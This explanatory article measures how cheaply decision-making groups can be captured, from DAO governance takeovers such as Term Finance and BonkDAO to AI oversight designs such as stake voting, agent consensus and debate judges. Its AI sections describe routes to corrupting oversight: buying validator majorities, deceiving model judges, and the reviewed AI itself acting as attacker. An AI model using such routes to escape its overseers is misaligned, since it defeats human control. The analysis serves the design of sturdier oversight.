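# Cost of capture compared with value controlled as a test for AI oversight mechanisms

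## What the test asks and the terms it uses

The test compares the cost of capture, which is what it would cost an attacker to control a group's decisions, with the value controlled, which is what those decisions are worth. An attacker can capture a group by buying, bribing, threatening, deceiving or replacing enough of its decision-makers. The test can be applied to committees, juries, shareholder votes and, more recently, groups of AI systems that check one another's work. It comes from blockchain security, where designers rely on it heavily, and related ideas appear in the economics of bribery. Few people have tried it on AI oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people or programs check what AI systems do and stop them when necessary.

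Suppose a panel of five people controls a $1 million fund, and any three of them can award a grant. An outsider wants to buy three votes for a grant to a company that does nothing. If each member would want $50,000 to make up for the risk of disgrace and the loss of a pleasant position, the votes would cost $150,000. Setting up the company and inventing its accounts would cost another $30,000.

*Capture* means gaining enough influence over the decision-makers to set their decisions. The *cost of capture* is what the attacker can expect to lose, on balance, by gaining and using it. Here that is $180,000, leaving out the risk that a member goes to the police. The *value controlled* is everything the panel's decisions can move, which is at least the $1 million in the fund. The *capture ratio* is the cost divided by the value, or 0.18 if the value is $1 million.

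If the ratio is below one, an attack may be profitable, depending on the *extractable value*, the part of the value controlled that this particular attacker can turn to their own ends. If the rules cap each grant at $400,000 and the outsider could get only one before somebody noticed, the profit would be $220,000. With a cap of $150,000, the same outsider would lose $30,000 by attacking, though the ratio would still be 0.18.

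Now suppose members own their seats and may sell them. The outsider buys three at $300,000 each, votes the grant through, and then sells the seats for $260,000 each. This takes far more money, but the outsider gets most of it back. The *capital required* is the money an attacker must have in hand for a time.

| | Bribing three members | Buying and reselling three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $180,000 | $930,000 |
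| Cost of capture | $180,000 | $150,000 |
| Value controlled | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Capture ratio | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Extractable value | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Attacker's profit | $220,000 | $250,000 |

For an attacker who can raise the money, buying seats is the cheaper route, and the cheapest route is the one that matters. Looking only at the $930,000 would therefore wrongly suggest that the panel is nearly safe. The $50,000 bribe is also a guess and may be too high, because a member who does not expect to cast the *pivotal vote*, the one that changes the outcome, may accept much less.

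The value controlled can also extend well beyond the fund. If a grant to one of two rival companies would move their share prices by $3 million, that sum counts too. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of voting on blockchains, observes that attackers there typically profit outside the voting system.

### Tokens, stake and DAOs

Most of the evidence about capture comes from blockchains, where seats that anyone can buy and resell are normal, though they are unusual on committees. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, so no single owner can alter it unnoticed. A *token* is a unit on such a ledger that people can own and trade, rather like a share in a company.

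A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, is a body whose funds and rules depend on votes recorded on a blockchain. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that they hold more than $30 billion. In most DAOs each token carries one vote, and owners can often delegate their votes to somebody who follows the issues more closely. A proposal passes if it wins a majority and turnout meets a quorum. Some DAOs then impose a *timelock*, a compulsory delay before the decision takes effect.

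One vote per token hands control to the rich. Rules that restrain large holders are hard to enforce, though, because a blockchain shows addresses, and one person can open as many addresses as they like. Suppose a DAO gave each address votes equal to the square root of its tokens. A holder of 10,000 tokens at one address would have 100 votes, but could get 1,000 by spreading the tokens evenly over 100 addresses.

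*Stake* is a deposit of tokens that gives its owner a vote or some other duty. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) describes it as collateral that the operators of a service forfeit if they misbehave. This forfeiture is called *slashing*, and it makes buying votes much more expensive because an attacker cannot resell the forfeited tokens.

### The attacker's profit

Pranav Garimidi, Scott Duke Kominers and Tim Roughgarden set out the basic framework for DAOs in 2022, in a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*. It comes down to one subtraction:

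attacker's profit = value of the attack − cost of acquiring votes − cost of executing the attack

They count a DAO as secure against such attacks when the result is negative. For the panel that took bribes, the result is $400,000 − $150,000 − $30,000 = $220,000, which is positive, so the panel fails the test.

Designers can try to change either term. They can lower the value of an attack by limiting what a vote can do, for instance by letting voters change the interest rate on a lending service but not rewrite the whole program. This has a limit, because a project that succeeds becomes a better target. Chicago Booth's *Battle around a blockchain* reports a related argument by the economist Eric Budish that the rewards for keeping a blockchain secure must grow with the amount an attacker could steal.

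A project can also make its votes more expensive to buy. Garimidi, Kominers and Roughgarden suggest that a project may want its token to be harder to trade. It could reward people for locking up their tokens, or give holders benefits such as entry to events. Loyal members who value the events will not sell cheaply, so an attacker has to pay a higher price despite having no use for the events.

The remaining term covers every obstacle between holding votes and profiting from them. A project can check voters' identities, delay voting rights on newly bought tokens, or give a trusted body a veto. The law is another such obstacle. *Decentralized Governance of Stablecoins with Closed Form Valuation* (2021) uses a separate symbol for the outside cost of an attack, and sets it at or near zero where attackers can hide behind pseudonyms. According to the paper, people assume that in traditional finance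 this cost is so high that an attack would never be profitable. A panel of named reviewers is presumably closer to the traditional finance case, and a crowd of anonymous software agents closer to the pseudonymous one.

The *indistinguishability* problem, as Garimidi, Kominers and Roughgarden call it, underlies all these devices. A market cannot distinguish someone who wants to improve a project from someone who wants to loot it, since both will buy large amounts at rising prices. Any rule that makes it easy for newcomers to gain influence also makes it easy for attackers. The problem is worst where strangers can buy votes. Whoever appoints a review panel can at least ask who the candidates are and who pays them, though a patient attacker can prepare for those questions.

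The publisher, a16z crypto, belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets, and Kominers discloses holding tokens and advising crypto projects. These interests might incline them to think that good design can make token voting safe, but they hardly affect the subtraction. The underlying worry also has support from the journal article *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, which warns that open trading lets large holders gather enough votes to enrich themselves at the expense of small ones.

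Those large holders may have been there from the start. *SoK* (2021), a survey of financial services on blockchains, uses the term *governance extractable value* for what voters can take from a system at its expense. Voters behave well as long as the income from honest management exceeds what they could take. If the token's price collapses, that income can fall below what they could take, and a new coalition may find an attack worthwhile even though the rules have not changed.

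### Cost of corruption and profit from corruption

In blockchain security research, *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) defines the *cost of corruption* as the least any adversary must lose to mount a successful attack, and the *profit from corruption* as the most an adversary can extract. A system is secure if the cost is greater than the profit. The cost of corruption corresponds to the cost of capture, and the profit from corruption corresponds to extractable value for the best-placed attacker.

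They prefer this test to two older ones. Computer scientists often assume that up to some fraction of participants will do anything, however destructive, while the rest follow the rules, which leaves out money. Game theorists ask whether each participant does best by behaving honestly when the others do, which leaves out outsiders who offer bribes and groups that act together. Comparing the cost of capture with the profit from it accounts for all three.

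Deb and colleagues also show how far extractable value can fall below value controlled. In June 2023 the Ethereum blockchain carried about $410 billion in assets, while its operators had staked only $33 billion. The attack that the paper analyses, in which corrupt operators sign two conflicting versions of the ledger, does not let anyone take all the assets, even though those figures make Ethereum look very insecure. The attackers profit when someone has already acted on the false version in a way that is hard to undo, such as an exchange handing over money. The distinction between extractable value and value controlled is sound, although Deb and colleagues work at EigenLabs, a blockchain company, and so have an interest in finding that blockchains are secure.

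The test can also understate the value controlled when the same people guard several things. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) studies operators who pledge one deposit to many services. In one example, three operators corrupt four services together and gain four units, but lose only three units of stake because they forfeit their deposits only once. If the five panel members ran four funds, the test would have to count the value of all four.

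Durvasula and Roughgarden also show why a margin matters. If attack costs always exceed attack profits by 10%, then in their model a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stake, from a software fault for example, can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1%. Without a margin, their model guarantees no such limit. However, they take the profits as given and call estimating them an important open problem. This is a large gap because half the test depends on those estimates.

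### What does not count as capture

Decision-makers can be wrong without having been captured. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of markets in which AI agents hire one another, had language models grade 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 answers that people had rated below standard. These were honest errors, but someone could capture the model by finding out which bad answers it tends to approve and submitting those on purpose, because deceiving a judge is one way of controlling its decisions. Sun and colleagues treat buying votes and inducing mistakes as separate routes to capture, and point out that requiring larger deposits from voters does not make inducing mistakes more expensive.

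An attacker who exploits a software bug does not need to win a vote. In 2016 an attacker used a fault in the code of The DAO, an early organization that had raised $150 million, to drain $50 million (Manzano Kharman and Smyth, 2024). Feichtinger and colleagues sorted 28 real incidents by method and found a fairly even spread over bribery, control of tokens, weaknesses in how people use the voting system, and faults in code or protocol. Professional auditors of DAOs look mostly for code and protocol faults, so a clean audit is poor evidence about the cost of capture.

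Lobbying is the hardest to separate from capture. *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (Harstad and Svensson, 2011) models a firm that dislikes a rule and can comply with it, bribe the regulator to get around it, or lobby the government to relax it. Under the test, a lobbyist who brings arguments to a minister has not captured the minister, who is still free to refuse. Many writers use the word "capture" more broadly. The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* applies it to public decisions that repeatedly favour a specific interest over the public interest, whether or not anybody took a bribe. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, accept that industry has an important role in making AI policy but warn that this role can grow into capture.

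There is no sharp line between influence and control. A regulator that gets all its technical knowledge from one company may end up deciding as the company wishes, even though no money has changed hands. The test works poorly in such cases because it is hard to say when influence became control, or what the capture cost.

### Four kinds of AI oversight

Applying the test to AI oversight is new and relies mostly on analogy. The blockchain work supplies the subtraction and the practice of looking for the cheapest attack, but not the prices. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates "evaluator capture", in which developers gain inflated scores by submitting the best of many versions of a model. Sun and colleagues analyse the cost of corrupting AI evaluators, but these evaluators approve payment for finished work, where the sum at stake is known. A decision about whether a powerful system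 is safe to run has no such known sum, and the attacker might be the AI system under review, which may have no use for money. Four designs are still worth testing in this way.

In *stake voting*, reviewers put down deposits and vote on whether an AI system's work or proposed action is acceptable, with larger deposits carrying more weight. Some versions are *Schelling games*, which pay reviewers for agreeing with the majority in the hope that they will agree on the truth. The deposit gives reviewers more to lose. Sun and colleagues note that a reviewer without one risks only future work, so a bribe for a false approval need not exceed what that work is worth. For a new account that may be almost nothing, even if the approval releases a large sum.

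A *reviewer panel* is a small group of people who can approve or block something, such as the release of a new model. It is like the earlier panel of five, but it controls a safety decision instead of a fund. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a related arrangement for a whole economy of AI agents, in which the agents write their own working rules, and humans judge disputes and hold each agent's owner responsible.

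*Agent consensus* means that several AI models judge the same question and the system acts on the majority view, or acts only if all of them agree. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as the models' votes. It can be much smaller than the number of models, because models that share training data or are copies of one another tend to make the same mistakes.

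In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a *debate judge*, either a person or another model, decides which has made the better case. An attacker has to win over only the judge. If the judge is a model, bribery won't work, so the attacker must deceive it or have it replaced, and the cost of capture may be mostly the effort of finding an argument that wins for the wrong side.

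## What it costs to buy a majority of tokens or stake

Buying votes is the easiest kind of capture to price, because tokens trade on open markets. An attacker usually needs far fewer than half the tokens in existence, pays more than the market price for them, and later recovers much of the money. The market value of half the tokens is therefore a poor estimate of the cost.

In a hypothetical DAO with 100 million tokens worth $1 each and a treasury of $3 million in cash, an attacker with a willing lender could gain control at a loss of about $14,000 if turnout is ordinary. Buying half the tokens at $1 each would cost $50 million, almost 17 times the treasury.

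### How many votes an attacker needs

Most token holders do not vote. Using data on 26 DAOs as of 31 March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found that on average only about 5% of all tokens were used in votes. In the invented DAO, that would be 5 million tokens. An attacker who buys slightly more than that from people who never vote can win even if every regular voter objects.

More holders might vote if they saw an attack coming, but many DAOs make this difficult. They require holders to assign their votes to themselves or a delegate before voting begins. The software then takes a *snapshot*, a single record of how many votes each person has, and ignores any tokens not assigned by then. An attacker with more tokens than everyone else has assigned is almost sure to win if the snapshot comes soon after the proposal. In several of the 26 DAOs, it came one block later, about 12 seconds on Ethereum.

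Some attackers would not have to buy any tokens. In six of the DAOs, at least one address already held more tokens than all holders had assigned to delegates. In three, a single delegate had a majority of the assigned votes.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures, from September 2025, for 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In the 36 that require some form of registration, holders had registered an average of 21% of eligible tokens. Registered tokens may still go unused, so this figure is closer to a ceiling on the votes an attacker would have to beat, and it does not mean that turnout has risen since 2024.

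Registration is low partly because many people leave their tokens with exchanges or lending services, which mostly do not vote with them. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these services held more tokens than holders had registered. An exchange that decided to vote with its customers' tokens would need no capital. According to Pahari and colleagues, the exchange Binance holds enough tokens of Lido, a large staking service, to decide Lido's votes.

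### What the tokens cost

A large order pushes up the price, and how far depends on how many tokens are for sale. Many tokens trade in a *constant-product pool*, a program that holds a stock of tokens and a stock of money and sets the price so that the two quantities, multiplied together, stay the same. If the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, then

cost of buying *q* tokens = *y* × *q* / (*x* − *q*)

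Suppose the invented DAO's pool holds 20 million tokens and $20 million. Buying 5 million tokens would cost $20 million × 5/15, or $6.67 million, and raise the price per token from $1 to $1.78. Buying 10 million would cost $20 million. No sum could buy all 20 million, because the price rises without limit as the pool empties.

Real pools are often shallower than this. Feichtinger and colleagues found that the tokens available on Uniswap, the largest exchange of this kind, never exceeded the number of assigned votes in any DAO they measured, and exceeded the average number of votes cast in only two. These figures leave out exchanges run by companies, so they understate what an attacker could buy. In 14 of the 28 real incidents in the same survey, an attacker used control of tokens.

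A thin market is therefore a form of protection. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models a large holder whose trading costs rise with the square of the amount traded, so a holder who needs half as many extra tokens pays a quarter as much in trading costs. The holder buys just enough tokens to win, and goes ahead if

private benefit > fall in the value of the tokens already held + extra cost of buying and later selling

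The danger of capture is greatest from a holder with an intermediate stake, because a small holder would have to buy too many tokens to reach a majority and a very large holder would lose too much from the damage. Data on 570 DAOs fit this pattern. Deposits grew more slowly where voting power was concentrated, and most slowly where the largest holder had an intermediate share. But slow growth is only indirect evidence of capture, because a DAO dominated by a few holders may put off new users for other reasons.

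### What the attacker gets back

The attacker needs $6.67 million in capital, but the cost of capture depends on how they sell the tokens afterward. If there are no fees and nobody else trades in the meantime, selling the 5 million tokens back to the pool returns the whole sum, because the formula works the same way in reverse. With a 0.3% fee on each trade, the attacker loses $40,000.

An attacker can resell the tokens wherever votes depend on a snapshot, since the attacker no longer needs them once the votes are cast. In November 2023, someone trying to take over Indexed Finance sold the tokens before voting ended.

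Usually other people do trade. A price of $1.78 attracts sellers, and if they push it back down to $1, the attacker's tokens sell for only $4 million. If news of the attack then halves the price, the tokens sell for $2.1 million.

The attacker can *hedge* by buying a contract that pays out if the price falls. Suppose a contract covering any fall below $1 costs $100,000. If the price halves, the contract pays $2.5 million, which offsets more than half of the loss. Such contracts may not exist for small tokens. Where they do, an attacker could buy more cover than needed and profit from the collapse, and this profit would count as extractable value.

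Borrowing avoids the problem, because the attacker owes tokens instead of dollars, so their price on the day of return does not matter. Suppose a lender wants collateral worth 150% of the loan and charges 10% interest a year. Borrowing 5 million tokens for ten days then ties up $7.5 million and costs $14,000. The attacker who took over Beanstalk in 2022 needed no collateral, because the loan lasted only one transaction. The main obstacle is supply, since other holders must have offered 5 million tokens for loan.

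| Route | Capital required | Cost of capture | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow for ten days | $7.5 million | $14,000 | 0.005 |
| Buy, and sell before anyone else trades | $6.7 million | $40,000 | 0.01 |
| Buy with a hedge, and sell after the price halves | $6.8 million | $2.2 million | 0.7 |
| Buy, and sell after the price returns to $1 | $6.7 million | $2.7 million | 0.9 |
| Buy, and sell after the price halves | $6.7 million | $4.6 million | 1.5 |
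| Buy, and forfeit the tokens | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | 2.2 |

The same DAO can therefore look easy to capture or fairly safe, depending on how attackers can acquire and resell tokens. A rule that blocks borrowing and quick resale may protect it more than a much higher token price would.

One such rule, used by some DAOs, gives votes only to people who lock up their tokens for a fixed period, from a week or two to as long as four years. An attacker then has to hold the tokens while the price falls. Pahari and colleagues report that no DAO with such a rule has suffered an attack by purchase. This is weak evidence because only 15 of their DAOs have one, though the result is what one would expect.

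Locking can also concentrate votes in intermediaries. Holders who want the income from locking but don't want to wait for their tokens to unlock deposit them with an intermediary, which locks them, keeps the votes and gives the holders a tradable substitute. One intermediary, Convex, has 53% of the votes in Curve, a large exchange, and another, Aura, has 65% in Balancer. An attacker could then try to take control of the intermediary instead of buying and locking tokens.

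Feichtinger and colleagues compared DAO treasuries with the market value of assigned votes, though no one has published the full set of costs in the table for real DAOs. They think the fairest comparison leaves out a DAO's own tokens, because those would lose value in an attack. The treasury of ENS, which runs a naming service, was worth 252% of its assigned votes with its own tokens included and only 10% without them. Gitcoin's figure fell from 416% to 41%. Ampleforth was the exception, with a treasury worth about five times its assigned votes even without its own tokens.

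They also point out that once this figure passes 50%, the holders of half the assigned votes could gain by dividing the treasury among themselves, even if their tokens became worthless. Gitcoin was close to 50%. These percentages compare the treasury with the market value of votes. That value is closer to the capital required than to the cost of capture, so a low percentage is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

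### The price of a vote without the token

An attacker who buys tokens just before a snapshot and sells them straight after is in effect renting votes. The market price of this rental is the drop in the token's price at the snapshot, because a buyer must hold the token at that moment to vote in the coming decision. If the invented DAO's token fell from $1 to $0.995, the votes attached to 5 million tokens would be worth $25,000.

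Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026), in *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, applied this idea to more than 230,000 votes on 39 financial platforms between September 2020 and January 2024. For each voter, they calculated the cost of buying the voter's whole holding from a constant-product pool in roughly the two minutes before the snapshot and the two minutes after it. They treat the difference as what the voter would pay for the right to vote.

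The estimates were 14% higher for people who voted against the status quo than for those who supported it. In decisions about partnerships, the gap was about 32%. When expected turnout was 10% higher, the average estimate was 16% lower, which makes sense if people value a vote by its chance of deciding the outcome. When turnout is low, an attacker therefore needs fewer votes, but each may cost more.

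These results are more useful for comparing decisions than for estimating what an attack would cost. All voters on a proposal face the same pool prices, so a higher estimate mostly reflects a larger holding. The holder may have bought it years earlier for other reasons. Buying a majority would also move the price much more than an ordinary voter's purchase does.

### Splitting tokens among many wallets

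A square-root rule restrains large holders only if they do not spread their tokens over many addresses, or *wallets*. *Concave is the New Linear* proves that the rule fails to restrain them even when each additional wallet costs money in transaction fees, which defenders of such rules cite as a deterrent.

Suppose each wallet costs *c* tokens in fees. An attacker with *a* tokens who puts *w* in each wallet can fill *a*/(*w* + *c*) wallets, and gets √*w* votes from each. The total is largest when *w* equals *c*, and then

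votes = *a* / (2√*c*)

The attacker's votes again rise in proportion to tokens, which the rule was meant to prevent. If fees are 0.01 tokens per wallet, someone with 10,000 tokens can get 50,000 votes by splitting them across wallets, while an honest holder with the same number in one wallet gets 100. Raising the fees reduces the votes each token yields, but doubling the tokens still doubles the votes. The same problem affects every rule that depends only on a wallet's balance. If a wallet of some size earns a vote, an attacker can fill as many wallets of that size as they can afford.

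The same paper recalculates the ten most recent votes, as of April 2026, in each of five large DAOs. Matching all the votes cast on Uniswap would take tokens worth $302.6 million on average with one vote per token, and about $75,000 under the square-root rule. For ENS the figures are $9.7 million and $6,600. The exercise is hypothetical and assumes that honest voters each keep their tokens in one wallet and that no more of them turn out. The figures also don't give a capture ratio, because $302.6 million is the market value of the tokens, not the value of what Uniswap's votes control. Still, the gap is so large that the assumptions would have to be badly wrong for the square-root rule to be secure. Rules that favour small holders therefore need a way to check that different voters are different people.

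### Falling prices and forfeited deposits

a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* explains why the prospect of destroying a token's value may deter no one from using the token to attack its blockchain, although people who run blockchains sometimes argue that it would deter everyone. Deb and colleagues make the same calculation in STAKESURE.

In a hypothetical case, 300 operators have each deposited $1,000 in tokens and earn $10 each for honest work. An attack succeeds if 100 of them take part, and a successful attack makes the token worthless. An outsider offers each operator who takes part $11 if the attack fails and $1 if it succeeds.

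| Operator's choice | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, no slashing | $1,010 | $0 |
| Accept, no slashing | $1,011 | $1 |
| Refuse, with slashing | $1,010 | $1,000 |
| Accept, with slashing | The bribe only | The bribe only |

Without slashing, an operator earns $1 more by accepting the bribe than by refusing it, whatever the others do. If the attack succeeds, the operator's deposit becomes worthless whether or not that operator accepted. The outsider destroys $300,000 of deposits for $100, and could offer less.

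With slashing, only operators who join the attack lose their deposits. An operator who expects the attack to succeed now wants at least $1,000 to join, so bribing 100 operators costs at least $100,000. If a third of the operators can corrupt a blockchain, slashing raises the cost of corruption from almost nothing to a third of all stake. For Ethereum, based on a total stake of $33 billion in June 2023, that would be $11 billion.

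The argument applies to small holders who take bribes. Someone who buys a third of the tokens and can neither hedge nor sell in time does lose money when the price falls, which is why the large holder in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* hesitates. The prospect of a falling price also deters nobody if the deposit is in a token whose value does not depend on the service under attack. In an example from a16z crypto, operators pledge Ethereum's token to guarantee a smaller service. They could wreck that service and the token's price would hardly move.

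Slashing works only if software can prove who did wrong. It can punish an operator who signs two contradictory versions of a ledger, because the signatures are proof, but not one who quietly refuses to process somebody's transactions. Slashing can also punish honest operators who misconfigure their machines, so Ethereum imposes light penalties when few operators err at once and heavy ones when many do. It cannot punish operators who have already withdrawn their deposits, so the network must also reject rival versions of the ledger that branch off too far back.

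Blockchains normally destroy slashed deposits, which punishes attackers but does not compensate their victims. Deb and colleagues propose using part of the deposits as insurance. Users who would lose from a false ledger, such as exchanges, bid in advance for cover, and operators earn the premiums. If an attack occurs, the slashed deposits pay the claims. Users who cannot get cover wait until they are sure which version of the ledger will stand.

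Insurance helps the test because the amount of cover people buy indicates how much an attacker could take from them, a figure that Durvasula and Roughgarden could not supply. But attackers might insure themselves too. If 80% of each slashed deposit went to insurance, an attacker who bought all the cover would recover 80% of the slashed money, and the cost of capture would fall from $11 billion to $2.2 billion plus premiums. Deb and colleagues therefore require the system to destroy part of every slashed deposit, and this part must exceed what an attacker could gain from people without insurance.

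### Stake in networks that score AI models

Some networks already use stake to judge the work of AI systems. The largest is Bittensor, whose tokens were worth about $2.1 billion in 2025. It consists of *subnets*, each a market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts. *Miners* run the models that do the work, and *validators* score it. The network divides newly created tokens among miners, validators and the subnet's founder according to these scores.

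The network gives more weight to scores from validators with more stake. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and lowers any higher score to that level. This prevents a group with little stake from inflating a miner's score, but a group with over half the stake can still raise or lower any miner's score.

A very small group can hold a majority of stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In more than half of them, under 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. In a subnet with 2,000 wallets, that would be fewer than 20 wallets. The percentages look extreme partly because most wallets belong to miners, who need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about two thirds of the stake in the median subnet. One person may also own several wallets, so the number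 of people could be smaller still.

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, suggest ignoring any stake above a cap set at the 88th percentile of holdings. On past data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, but they calculate this from the wallets that existed. A cap is another rule that depends only on a wallet's balance, so large holders could defeat it by splitting their stake across more wallets unless the network limits new wallets in some other way.

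Bittensor changed its design the day after their data end. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) explains that *staking* in a subnet now means buying the subnet's own token from a constant-product pool, so the earlier formula gives the price of influence. Buying a quarter of the pool's tokens costs a third as much money as the pool holds, and buying half costs as much as it holds. If validators and their backers already hold more tokens than the pool does, an outsider cannot buy a majority from the pool at any price and has to wait for existing holders to sell.

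This protects a subnet against a sudden purchase, but the money is again mostly capital required rather than spent, because the buyer can sell the tokens back. The penalties that Lui and Sun describe reduce the earnings of validators who disagree with the rest, but not their deposits. A buyer with a majority would avoid even these penalties, because the majority decides what counts as disagreement. Stake also earns income, and in the older data the correlation between validators' stake and rewards was between 0.80 and 0.95. Holding a majority for a few months might therefore cost little, or even be profitable.

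Lui and Sun measured a market for AI work, so applying their results to oversight is an extrapolation. If a company or regulator relied on a subnet's scores to decide which AI systems were safe to use, the value controlled would include all the consequences of that decision, but the cost of buying the scores would still depend on the subnet's pool. That cost might be small compared with what the developer of a rejected system would gain from approval.

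Slashing would be hard to add. The threat of losing a third of all stake is a convincing deterrent on a blockchain because contradictory signatures prove guilt, but a generous score for a dangerous model looks the same whether the validator was corrupt or mistaken. A network could instead slash validators who disagree with the majority, but once an attacker had bought a majority, that rule would confiscate the deposits of honest validators.

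## What DAO takeovers cost and what they controlled

Few DAO takeovers have usable figures for both the cost of capture and the value controlled. In those that do, the attacker spent a tiny fraction of the value they gained control of. In August 2026 an attacker spent about $1,200 on votes at Term Finance and took $8.5 million. In September another spent $20,200 to control $9.5 million on the Neutron blockchain. But some cheap attacks failed, and nobody knows how many DAOs would be cheap to capture but have been left alone by attackers.

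### Term Finance

Term Finance is a lending service on Ethereum. Some customers kept their money in *vaults*, programs that pool deposits and lend them out, and each vault had its own DAO. On 23 August 2026 an attacker used these DAOs to take money from six vaults. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) puts the loss at about 68% of the $12.45 million in all of Term's vaults.

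Depositors received shares in a vault, but they could vote only after converting the shares into a separate voting token, and almost nobody had done so. According to BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), only 0.535 voting tokens existed in the largest vault when the attacker made the decisive proposal. The attacker owned 0.485 tokens, or 90.66% of the total, which had cost half an ether (Ethereum's currency). According to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, nobody else had any voting tokens in the other five vaults, so the attacker bought every vote in each one for $5.

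In *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, Anmol (2026) gives the quorum as 5%. The software measured it against the voting tokens in existence, not all the shares in the vault, so about $66 worth of shares would have met it in the largest vault.

Reports differ on the price of the votes. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) gives $951, a figure taken from a news site that neither BlockSec nor Anmol gives. Nexus Mutual's headline figure of "less than $30" covers the five small deposits but leaves out the half ether. Sawinyh's *Term Finance* (2026) records a price of $2,387.30 per ether at the time of the theft. At that price, the half ether was worth $1,194 and the whole outlay was about $1,220. The $951 figure would be right if ether was about 22% cheaper six days earlier, when the attacker bought. With any of these figures, the capture ratio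 is about 0.0001 or less. The half ether was also a share in the vault that the attacker then emptied, so the attacker recovered most of it along with the other depositors' money.

About four hours after the theft, Sawinyh disputed that the attacker needed a majority, because the attacker held only 0.017% of the vault's shares and nobody cast a veto. BlockSec later read the contract and concluded, more convincingly, that a proposal passed only if the votes for it outnumbered the votes against. The attacker held almost all of the votes despite owning so few shares.

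Term also had a seven-day delay between a decision and its execution, but the DAO could change this delay, and the attacker's proposal began by setting it to zero. The proposal was public for six days under a title copied from routine business. A depositor who noticed it could have done little except withdraw, because the software had already recorded who held voting tokens and no one could cancel a proposal.

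The depositor who owned nearly all of the largest vault converted 2,837 of its roughly 2,838 shares into voting tokens about an hour and a half after the theft. If the depositor had done this before the attack, an attacker would have needed to deposit about $7 million to outvote them. Other late conversions took away the attacker's majority in two of the smaller DAOs and saved two vaults that the attacker had not yet emptied.

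### Neutron

Neutron, one of a family of linked blockchains called Cosmos, went into maintenance mode in June 2026. According to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, an attacker then spent $20,200 on its tokens, enough to pass a vote giving them control of two applications, Astroport and Drop. The applications' contracts held $9.5 million, so the capture ratio was about 0.002.

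The attacker got away with much less. Neutron's operators halted the network soon after the vote, and the operators of the neighbouring Cosmos Hub halted theirs for about 24 hours. By then the attacker had moved $1.8 million to Ethereum. During the halt, the Cosmos Hub operators transferred about 1.73 million Cosmos Hub tokens from the attacker's wallet to the control of a group of companies.

The attacker could therefore extract about a fifth of the value controlled, but still received almost 90 times the money spent. The defence also depended on outsiders. All Cosmos Hub users lost access to it for a day because of a vote on a different blockchain.

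### BonkDAO

BonkDAO managed the community treasury of BONK, a token on the Solana blockchain. On 30 June 2026 an attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a reform of the organization but included an instruction to send the attacker 4.43 trillion BONK, nearly the whole treasury. The proposal needed votes equal to 1% of all BONK, or about 880 billion tokens. The attacker assembled about 882 billion, and opponents cast 0.7 billion. The software transferred the treasury as soon as voting closed on 6 July.

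Security firms value the votes and the treasury slightly differently. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) values the attacker's votes at $4.09 million and the treasury at $20.5 million. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) gives $4.4 million and $21.2 million, and Halborn also values the votes at $4.4 million. The difference matters little here because the votes and the treasury both consisted of BONK, so the attacker needed about one token for every five in the treasury, regardless of the token's price.

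These sums are the capital the attack required. The attacker withdrew the 882 billion tokens after the vote, and Hypernative concludes that the attack cost only transaction fees. That estimate is too low because buying 1% of a token's supply pushes up its price. QuillAudits also reports that the attacker borrowed some of the tokens, and the rest may have lost value since. None of the three firms says how much the attacker recovered by selling the tokens, so the cost of capture is between almost nothing and $4.4 million.

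The value of what the attacker took is just as uncertain. The treasury was worth about $20 million at market prices, but the attacker may be able to turn far less of it into money. The attacker took about 5% of all BONK, and selling so much would drive the price down. BonkDAO had also identified the exchange wallets used to buy the votes and had told the police. Halborn traced only about $188,000 worth to an exchange.

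BonkDAO's quorum protected it more than its voters did. Without the quorum, the attacker could have outvoted the opposition with about $3,500 worth of tokens. The quorum required 1% of the whole token supply, which made the votes more than 1,000 times as expensive, but they still cost only a fifth of the value they controlled.

### Smaller cases from 2026

An attacker gained control of Hifi Finance's DAO through a last-minute ballot in October, then created 25 million new governance tokens and moved about $1 million of users' collateral. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* bases this account on a single blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, and does not report what the votes cost.

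The attack on Token of Power, a small project, in June also relied on new tokens. An attacker cheaply acquired more than half the votes, created 10 billion tokens and used them to take $1.58 million in ether from a pool where people traded the token, according to BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes*. MEXC's *Token Of Power Governance Exploit Drains $1.58 Million In WETH, TRM Says* (2026) adds that the rules imposed no delay, so the attacker could propose, vote and execute within seconds. Anyone who counted only the project's treasury would have missed the pool and underestimated the value controlled.

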